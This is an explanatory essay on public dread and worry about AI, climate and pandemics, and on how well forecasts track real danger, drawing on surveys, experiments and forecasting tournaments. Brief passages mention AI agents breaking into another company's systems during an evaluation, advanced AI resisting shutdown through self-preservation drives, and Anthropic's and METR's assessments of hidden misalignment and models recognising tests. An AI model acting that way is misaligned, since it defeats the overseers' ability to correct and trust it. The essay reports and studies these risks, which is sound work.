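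Many Americans are hopeful and worried at once. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 35% were excited about AI and 80% were concerned about it, so at least 15% were both. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reported that 45% thought the use of AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person and 35% thought it would make life worse. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of respondents considered AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

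Present harms worry more people than extinction does. In the YouGov survey about technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of its September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. This is a fear of how other people will use the AI they control, which fits poorly with the idea that people mainly dread AI that nobody controls.

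Jobs are another common worry. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. But people are less worried about their own jobs. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41% of those with a job were somewhat or very worried that they would lose it or some of their hours because of AI. Gallup (2026) found that young people had become especially skeptical and that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement.

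Some objections to AI are moral. In the Wisconsin survey, 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 64% that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. A person could hold either view and still think that engineers have AI fully under control.

The view that AI is moving too fast comes closest to a sense of lost control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans held this view in February, and a poll by the Associated Press and NORC put the figure at 64% in October. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Someone who wants a slower pace may feel that events are out of their control, or may only want time to retrain for another job.

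### Machines that act on their own

Experiments can show more than polls about whether people fear AI because it escapes control. In *Suspicious of AI*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to AI's autonomy, its ability to operate without human instructions. They measured how much people thought AI threatened society and whether they believed conspiracy theories about AI, such as the claim that it gathers information to control humanity.

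The first study surveyed 300 Americans. Those who thought AI was more autonomous were more likely to believe in the conspiracies (a correlation of 0.32) and to see a threat to society (0.28). The link between autonomy and feeling powerless because of AI was weaker (0.19). People who felt powerless did see a much greater threat to society (0.66), as the control hypothesis predicts. But the questions asked whether people felt powerless or worried "because of AI", so someone with a low opinion of AI might agree with all of them.

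Most participants did not feel very powerless. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.0 for powerlessness and 2.8 for the threat to society. People can apparently worry about what AI will do to society without feeling that it has taken away much of their own control.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what might explain the link between AI autonomy and conspiracy beliefs. Powerlessness did not significantly account for it, although autonomous AI might be expected to make people feel powerless and therefore more likely to suspect a plot. A separate measure of lack of control accounted for a small part of the link (an indirect effect of 0.03), and perceived threat to society accounted for more (0.11). These measures overlapped heavily, so the survey can't separate them well.

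Three experiments with 1,597 people in total provide better evidence about causes. Participants read about an imaginary AI system, either a shopping assistant or a bank's chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the system could work without instructions or information from users, and whether it served the users' interests or the company's. Participants then rated the threat that such technology posed to society on the same 7-point scale. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating.

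| Experiment | AI was more autonomous | AI served the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, 400 Americans | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Bank chatbot, 400 Americans | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Shopping assistant, 797 Americans and Chinese | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Both features also strengthened conspiracy beliefs in every experiment, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, these results show that describing an AI as more autonomous can make people distrust it. Zhao and colleagues measured powerlessness only in the survey, so the experiments don't show whether feeling powerless is the reason.

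A machine that needs no instructions is harder to control, so people may have judged it more dangerous by ordinary reasoning. The descriptions of autonomy also raised the possibility that the AI could invade privacy, which people may dislike for other reasons. In two of the three experiments, whose side the AI was on mattered more than whether it acted alone. This suggests people will tolerate losing some control to a system they think serves them.

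The stakes may matter as well. *Personality traits vs AI attitudes, ethics and well-being* describes a study of reactions to AI systems that differed in their autonomy and in how critical their task was. Both British and Arab participants had the strongest ethical concerns when a highly autonomous system had a critical task. Someone who simply multiplied the chance of a mistake by its severity would also be most concerned about these systems.

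### Do people who feel in control fear AI less?

Other researchers have studied locus of control, people's general belief about whether they determine what happens to them. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors* (Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 281 British people and 281 people from Arab Gulf countries about AI and their own well-being. Those with a more internal locus, who believed more strongly in their own control, thought AI contributed more to their well-being. The standardized effect was 0.11 in the British sample, which was barely significant, and 0.28 in the Arab sample. An external locus, the belief that outside forces determine what happens, had practically no effect in either sample.

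Neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, had an effect of −0.27 among the British and −0.23 among the Arabs. It therefore had a larger effect than an internal locus of control in Britain, and nearly as large an effect in the Gulf. The study can't show cause, because it surveyed everyone only once. It also adapted a general well-being questionnaire by asking people to think of AI as they answered, so cheerful people may have scored high whatever they thought of AI.

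*Attitude Towards AI* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, examined fear more directly. People with a more external locus of control were more afraid of AI, as were those who believed in conspiracies and those who thought AI systems seldom explained their decisions. People with a more internal locus were more accepting of AI. These findings support the control hypothesis, although here too a correlation can't show which came first. Both papers cover 281 British and 281 Arab participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

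Other findings are less consistent. Kerbage and colleagues' survey of young adults in four Arab countries found no direct link between internal or external locus of control and fear of robots and AI. Liebherr and colleagues cite a study by Novozhilova and others in which people with a weaker internal locus were more comfortable with AI in daily life. People who feel less in control of their lives may be glad to let a competent system make some decisions.

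A sense of control may also make people too calm. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 543 people from several countries. People with a more internal locus of control had more positive attitudes to AI, partly because they tended to neglect its possible dangers. The measure of this neglect overlapped strongly with the measures of attitudes, and the survey can't establish cause. But people used to controlling their own lives may assume that AI can be controlled too, just as drivers tend to think they are safer than passengers.

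Locus of control is a lasting trait, but researchers can change how much control people have over a particular AI system. In *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025) asked 316 British and 323 Arab participants to imagine contacting their internet provider about a bill or a fault. In some scenarios they had to deal with an AI agent, and in others they could choose a human instead, perhaps after a wait. The researchers also varied whether participants knew of other people who had used the AI successfully.

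Everyone rated all four scenarios in random order. Having control reassured participants. When nobody they knew had used the AI, being able to choose a human instead lowered British participants' average concern about risks and ethics from 5.1 to 4.1 on a scale from 0.5 to 8, and Arab participants' from 4.5 to 4.0. Knowing of other people's good experiences with the AI lowered British concern almost as much, to 4.3, but hardly changed Arab concern.

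This is good evidence that having the option to avoid AI can reduce everyday concerns about it. However, the researchers explained freedom of choice to participants before presenting the scenarios, so some may have guessed what they were supposed to say. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, which also covers 316 British and 323 Arab participants, links neuroticism to fear of AI and an internal locus of control to acceptance of it, with weaker effects than expected.

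Alshakhsi and colleagues considered using a self-driving car but chose a chatbot because fear of the car might have masked the effect of having a choice. This is a reason to be cautious about applying their result to existential dread. Being able to speak to a human about a phone bill does not help anyone avoid a catastrophe that affects everyone.

### Stories about AI taking control

Most people have never experienced a serious loss of control over AI, so they learn about it from news, films and other people. A 2026 preprint, *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, tested whether stories alone can cause anxiety. In a randomized experiment with 314 people, stories in which AI had control over humans made participants more anxious about losing their jobs to it. The size of the effect depended on how useful participants thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use.

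The effect remained after the researchers allowed for core self-evaluations, a trait that includes a general sense of control over one's life. In a further study of 1,189 people, those who saw AI as having more control over humans were more anxious about their jobs. That study found only a correlation, so the evidence of cause comes from the experiment. But a story in which AI controls humans also makes it look highly capable, and readers may have become anxious because they concluded that it could do their work. The researchers measured fear for jobs, so the results don't show that the stories made people dread extinction.

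Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested stories about extinction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

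These experiments were large and randomized, so they are strong evidence against the common criticism that existential warnings distract the public from problems such as bias, though only for short-term effects on opinion. They also show that information can raise concern without changing anyone's personal control. But they don't show why concern rose, because a headline about catastrophe may alarm people, give them a new argument or remind them of a danger they already believed in, and each would raise reported concern.

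None of this research follows people long enough to show whether stories cause lasting dread. To separate the danger in a story from the lack of control, researchers could give two groups the same account of an AI system that escapes and harms people, changing only how it ends. After a week and the same amount of damage, engineers shut the system down in one version, and it breaks down by itself in the other. If the second group is more afraid, the lack of human control adds to people's fear. Even then, some of the extra fear would be reasonable, because a system that nobody could stop might do more damage next time.

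### AI anxiety in the clinic

AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo describes it as a response to stress that can worsen existing symptoms, and sorts it into five overlapping kinds:

- anxiety about being unable to learn and keep up
- anxiety about losing one's job or role
- distrust of AI systems and anxiety about losing control
- anxiety about identity and what separates humans from machines
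- existential anxiety about the future

"Loss of control" has yet another meaning in this list, where it covers surveillance, biased treatment and decisions that nobody can explain, for instance about a loan or medical care. Fear that AI will destroy humanity belongs to existential anxiety, although Jo thinks distrust of AI systems can grow into it. A patient who tells a doctor that AI is out of control could therefore mean an employer's monitoring software or the destruction of humanity, and the doctor would need to discuss these differently.

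Jo recommends asking what patients have experienced with AI, what exactly they fear, and how it affects their sleep, work and relationships. The clinician should then judge whether the fear is realistic or out of proportion to the threat. This may be fairly easy with a translator who has lost most of her clients, but it is much harder with someone who fears extinction, since experts disagree enormously about how likely that is. The clinician can still establish whether that patient is sleeping, even without knowing whether the patient's forecast is wrong.

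Treatment aims partly to restore a sense of control. It can include cognitive and behavioral therapy, help finding meaning, and teaching patients how AI works. Jo cites a study in which people who understood AI better were less anxious about it. This may be because knowledge is reassuring, or because anxious people avoid the subject. But knowledge doesn't seem to remove fear of the worst outcomes. In the YouGov survey about technology, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry worried that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of the public.

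Jo also describes an older argument that people are anxious about AI because they misunderstand it. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2017 that the public imagined machines acting alone and overlooked the humans who build and run them. This was a reasonable criticism of much of what people said about AI at the time. It is less convincing now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems during an evaluation. The humans behind a system still matter, but they may not be able to stop everything it does.

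Evidence about the clinical effects is still thin. In one study that Jo cites, stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12% of the differences in anxiety among 217 Romanian adults. The researchers used a general measure of technological stress and surveyed participants only once, so anxious people may have found new technology more stressful to begin with. Jo concludes that nobody has yet shown that AI anxiety directly causes mental illness.

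### Can trust replace personal control?

If the nurse's hospital installs an AI system that decides which patients to treat first, she will have to rely on others to make it safe, just as she relies on the engineers at the storm surge barrier. But proxy control works only if the people she trusts have some control themselves, as the engineers do when they close the barrier's gates. If an AI system has escaped its developer, even an honest company cannot control it for her. She therefore has to trust both the company's intentions and its ability to stop the system.

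Few Americans trust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in their executives, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Semafor reports that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Although 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were also concerned about human survival, these percentages alone don't show whether distrust explains the fear. At least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100), but the overlap would be about 54% (0.74 × 0.73) even if the two were unrelated. We would need the actual overlap to tell whether distrustful people are more likely to be concerned.

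People may be more willing to rely on independent authorities. In the same poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. This suggests that many people would accept control by others, provided the companies don't judge their own work. But they may want the standards simply because they expect them to prevent accidents.

Fear of AI may depend partly on trust in the government. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about this in 2023. In 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, so liberals may have lost confidence that the government would protect them. Neither group had much personal control over AI in either year. But liberals may also have heard more warnings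 from people they trust, or come to dislike the technology companies for other reasons.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments support the idea more directly, because people saw AI as less of a threat when it served its users. But reassurance doesn't always reduce worry, since young people in Hickman's survey who felt reassured by their governments were no less worried about climate change.

Researchers could test whether trust replaces control by describing a hospital AI system with the same record of mistakes to three groups of nurses. They would tell the first group that nurses could overrule the system, the second that an independent inspector could switch it off within minutes, and the third only that the manufacturer promised it was safe. If the inspector calmed nurses as much as the power to overrule did, trust would be a good substitute for personal control. If the promise worked just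 as well, nurses would feel safe without being better protected.

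## Does stronger dread mean greater danger?

Dread could rank hazards correctly, match their probability, or rise when the evidence gets worse, and it could do any of these without the others. A bathroom scale can be partly right in the same way. If it always adds ten kilograms, it gives everyone the wrong weight but still shows which of two people is heavier and whether either has gained weight. If it is stuck at 70 kilograms, it is right about anyone who weighs that much but never shows a change. The nurse in Rotterdam may be right to dread floods more than shark attacks and still think a flood is much more likely than it is.

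Dread is a poor guide to how many people a hazard kills in an average year. In the survey that Gregory and Mendelsohn analyzed, the number of deaths people expected from a hazard had almost no effect on how much they dreaded it. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) cites an estimate that preventable medical errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and adds that few people would avoid hospitals even if they knew this.

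But deaths in a typical year can be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. The second kills 10,000 people a year on average, ten times as many as the first, so someone who dreads it more has ranked the two correctly. But there is a 99% chance that it will kill nobody in the next decade, and death records from that decade would then make her ranking look wrong.

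Dread seems more likely to rise when evidence of danger worsens suddenly than when it worsens gradually. Worry about COVID-19 rose within weeks as the outbreak grew, but Americans' concern about AI has stayed level since 2023, and people get used to unusual weather. These findings are only suggestive, because concern is not the same as dread.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 30 of them. If it rains on 60, her estimates were too low, and if it rains on five, they were too high. A single rainy day is very weak evidence about her calibration, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

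Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it rains and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it stays dry.

This works badly for catastrophes that can happen only once. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe this century, and her untroubled colleague thinks there is a 1% chance. If the century passes safely, the nurse scores 0.01 and the colleague 0.0001. The colleague has the better score, but a safe century was 90% likely even if the nurse was exactly right. After waiting more than seventy years, someone who initially found them equally credible should give the colleague's view a probability of only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52%. And if the catastrophe is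 human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

The useful evidence therefore comes from disasters whose outcomes we know and from short-range forecasts about the same threats.

### Driving after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles that October than a year earlier, and 12% fewer that December. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer wanted to know whether some of those who stopped flying had driven instead and died on the road.

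In the first eight months of 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of 2000, a normal increase. In the last three months of the year, they drove 2.8% more. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%. Driving returned to normal about a year after the September 11 attacks.

Fatal crashes rose and fell over the same period. Gigerenzer compared each month with the 1996–2000 average, adjusted slightly for the trend earlier in 2001. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

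If these people were avoiding planes, they had chosen the more dangerous way to travel. By Gigerenzer's figures, a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. Driving 600 miles is therefore about 50 times as dangerous as flying, and would have been safer only if terrorism had made flying more than about 50 times as dangerous as usual. In late September 2001 nobody could be sure that it hadn't, but few people would have compared the risks this way.

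Researchers dispute both the cause and the number of the deaths, with some estimates as high as 2,300. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes an analysis by psychologist Alexander Rothman and colleagues, who found that the rate of traffic deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region closest to the World Trade Center. Fatal accidents involving drugs or alcohol also rose sharply there. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. If they are right, the attacks led to road deaths mainly by upsetting drivers rather than by keeping travelers off planes. However, deaths also increased in many states far from New York, particularly in the Midwest, and tended to increase more where people were driving more.

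*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that an earlier version of Gigerenzer's study, which covered only three months, may have committed an ecological fallacy by drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population. National totals show that Americans flew less, drove more and died more often on the roads, but not that the people who gave up flying were the ones who died. Some people may also have driven because new security checks had made flying a nuisance. Gigerenzer accepts that the study can't rule out every other explanation.

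Spaniards reacted differently after bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people on March 11, 2004. They took fewer trains, but only for about two months, and they did not drive more. Traffic and fatal accidents both fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made one more attack less of a shock. In both countries, dread made people avoid what had frightened them, but it seems to have led to more deaths only where the obvious alternative was more dangerous.

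Gigerenzer also doubts that lack of control fully explains why people fear terrorist attacks more than driving, because a front-seat passenger has little control over the car and usually isn't afraid.

The return to normal after a year is hard to interpret. People may have stopped picturing the attacks, in which case their fear had depended more on their memories than on the danger. But a year without another hijacking was also some evidence that flying was safe.

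### Forecasts of COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people made the opposite mistake and expected too little harm. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other British adults for four forecasts (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2020 with what happened.

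| Forecast | Experts | Laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 |

The number of deaths was an official count, but the other outcomes are later estimates. Even so, the laypeople were clearly wrong in both directions. They thought the virus was three or four times as deadly to infected Britons as it was, but they expected barely a quarter of the deaths because they greatly underestimated how far it would spread. A typical participant could have been too frightened of catching the virus and not frightened enough of the pandemic, so whether they were too worried depends on which danger is meant.

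For each forecast, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a test of numeracy did only slightly better, at 0.7. The experts were overconfident, but their ranges were still a much better guide than the public's.

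The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, so they may not represent those who advised the government. But specialists in modeling infectious diseases also had trouble forecasting the pandemic. In mid-March 2020, a group of 18 such experts in the United States gave an 80% chance that the country would have reported between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by March 29. It reported 139,061. Their range for American deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, contained the later count of about 380,000.

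Experts underestimated COVID-19 but overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and the ranges they gave were too narrow both times. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts, in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of the seven forecasts that described a best case, four still predicted more deaths than occurred.

Feedback seems to help people make well-calibrated forecasts. Weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained, are well calibrated, but nobody gets that kind of practice with pandemics. The public may also hear most from overconfident experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that the more often the media consulted experts, the more overconfident those experts were about geopolitical events.

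Forecasts of an epidemic can also change its course. If a forecast of 200,000 deaths frightens people into staying at home, fewer people will die and the forecast will look exaggerated. A forecast of few deaths may encourage people to go out, and so prove too low. When people have some control over a threat, the accuracy of their fear depends partly on what it makes them do.

### How severe could warming be?

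The strongest evidence about the future concerns the climate, because physics limits what can happen. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It expected the world to be about 2.7°C warmer by the end of this century than in the late 19th century with intermediate emissions, and 4.4°C warmer with very high emissions.

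Sea-level rise matters more to the nurse than average temperature does. The IPCC's likely range for 2100 is 44 to 76 centimeters with intermediate emissions. The IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two meters with very high emissions, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up, and it gave no probability for such a rise. The nurse therefore has good reason to fear a two-meter rise, even though engineers can prepare for half a meter.

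Some later research is more worrying. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4.5°C of warming, which is above the IPCC's likely range but within its very likely one. Other climate scientists dispute this estimate. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected warming of more than 3°C and should study whether it could cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. They did not claim that either was likely, but said there had been too little research to know.

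Future warming depends on emissions as much as on physics. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, well below the IPCC's figure for very high emissions. In Hickman's survey, 56% of young people agreed that humanity was doomed. The IPCC's findings don't support that view if it means that extinction is likely, but some respondents may only have meant that life will get much worse. The findings also contradict the belief that climate change will cause no serious harm.

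### How likely is another pandemic?

The nurse also expects another pandemic, and she is probably right. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) uses four centuries of records to estimate that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of happening in any year. The nurse may have to work for another 30 years, and the chance over that period is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). In 2021, the Center for Global Development estimated a higher annual chance of 2.5 to 3.3%. At 3.3%, the chance over 30 years is about 63%.

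These figures are based on the assumption that the risk is the same every year and independent of other years. Marani and colleagues thought the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades as new diseases spread from animals to people more often. Better vaccines could make pandemics less deadly. Historical records also don't cover viruses that somebody might engineer, and forecasts for those are much less certain.

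### The forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants tried to estimate the most extreme risks. They were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in the particular threat.

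| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about eight for extinction from AI and a hundred for engineered pathogens. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much. They consider this puzzling if everyone was weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant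 future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

The worried participants may have had a good reason for that pattern, though it looks bad for them. Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give a low probability for the next few years and a high one for the century. Months of argument also moved the superforecasters as little as they moved the experts.

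By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected, as measured by four of the questions. Three concerned scores on standard AI tests, and the fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

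| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

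Both mistakes could have made people too calm. Someone who underestimates AI's progress will think there is more time to make it safe, and someone who overestimates climate technology will think emissions are easier to fix. But faster AI progress may also bring benefits, and these were only a few of the questions.

Across the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to trust groups of forecasters over any one of them.

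The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to believe, but they found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about existential risks. So the superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to doubt their low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher estimate was right. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

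### Why AI experts disagree

Individual experts disagree even more than these medians suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. At least one of them must be badly wrong, so expertise in AI does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

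Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that people could always turn AI off, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

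The experts therefore disagree about danger largely because they disagree about objective control. They have reason to be calm if they think the off switch will work and reason to be alarmed if they think a capable system would prevent its use, regardless of how much control they feel.

The least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of all those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Some experts may have been calm because they didn't know such arguments. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and the most concerned experts knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the few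 safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, so the percentages may not represent AI experts as a whole.

### What counts as a catastrophe?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report much higher probabilities over a much shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

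The Delphi study's results differ from the tournament's partly because the two defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, as well as some harms not measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, would qualify. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its participants gave AI well under a 1% chance of causing that many by 2030.

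Readers could also misinterpret the 18 risks by combining them. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but it would be only 10% if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against treating their figures, which describe what experts believe, as calibrated frequencies.

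The experts also estimated that practical, cost-effective measures by governments and companies would reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. In their opinion, people acting together have substantial control over the danger but can't remove it.

Even among experts, concern and estimated severity can differ. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among the risks that most concerned them, but 20th for severity. This may be because all the experts chose their top concerns, while only those with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk. People may also worry about some risks for reasons that a severity scale based on deaths and dollar losses leaves out.

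### Evidence from current AI models

Tests of existing AI systems provide another kind of evidence. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on its own models, in which it assessed, among other risks, misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behavior in every context. It also acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

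METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

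The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

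These reviews give little support to the fear that Anthropic's models of July 2026 would cause a catastrophe. They also give little reason for calm about later models, because limited capabilities protect people only until models become more capable. If the nurse dreads what AI may do in 2035, a low risk in 2026 doesn't show that she is wrong.

### Are frightened people better or worse forecasters?

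To find out whether dread makes people more accurate, researchers would have to measure dread and accuracy in the same people. No study seems to have done this for climate change, pandemics or AI. Recchia and colleagues compared accuracy with expertise, numeracy, age and gender. The Forecasting Research Institute compared it with estimates of existential risk, but a forecaster can put the chance of extinction at 10% without feeling dread.

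The national experiment on terrorism after September 11 comes closest to answering this question. On average, Americans put their own risk of being hurt in an attack in the coming year at about one in five, which would have been right only if around 57 million of them had been hurt. Fear led to higher estimates than anger did, so it made people less accurate. But the experiment induced brief fear and did not test lasting dread.

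The same fear could have improved other forecasts, because raising an estimate can make it more accurate if it was too low. If fear raised every estimate by half, an American who put the chance of being hurt by terrorists at 20% would say 30%, which is less accurate. A Briton who expected 20,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 would say 30,000, which is closer to the 75,346 who died. But if the same Briton thought the virus killed 40 of every 1,000 people it infected, fear would raise that estimate to 60, further from the actual 11.8.

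Until somebody does the research, the nurse's dread is not evidence that she exaggerates the danger or that she has noticed something her colleague has missed. Her colleague's calm is equally uninformative. Judging which of them is closer to the truth requires evidence about the sea, the dikes, viruses and AI systems. Whether a small chance of disaster justifies an alarm also depends on what the precautions would cost.

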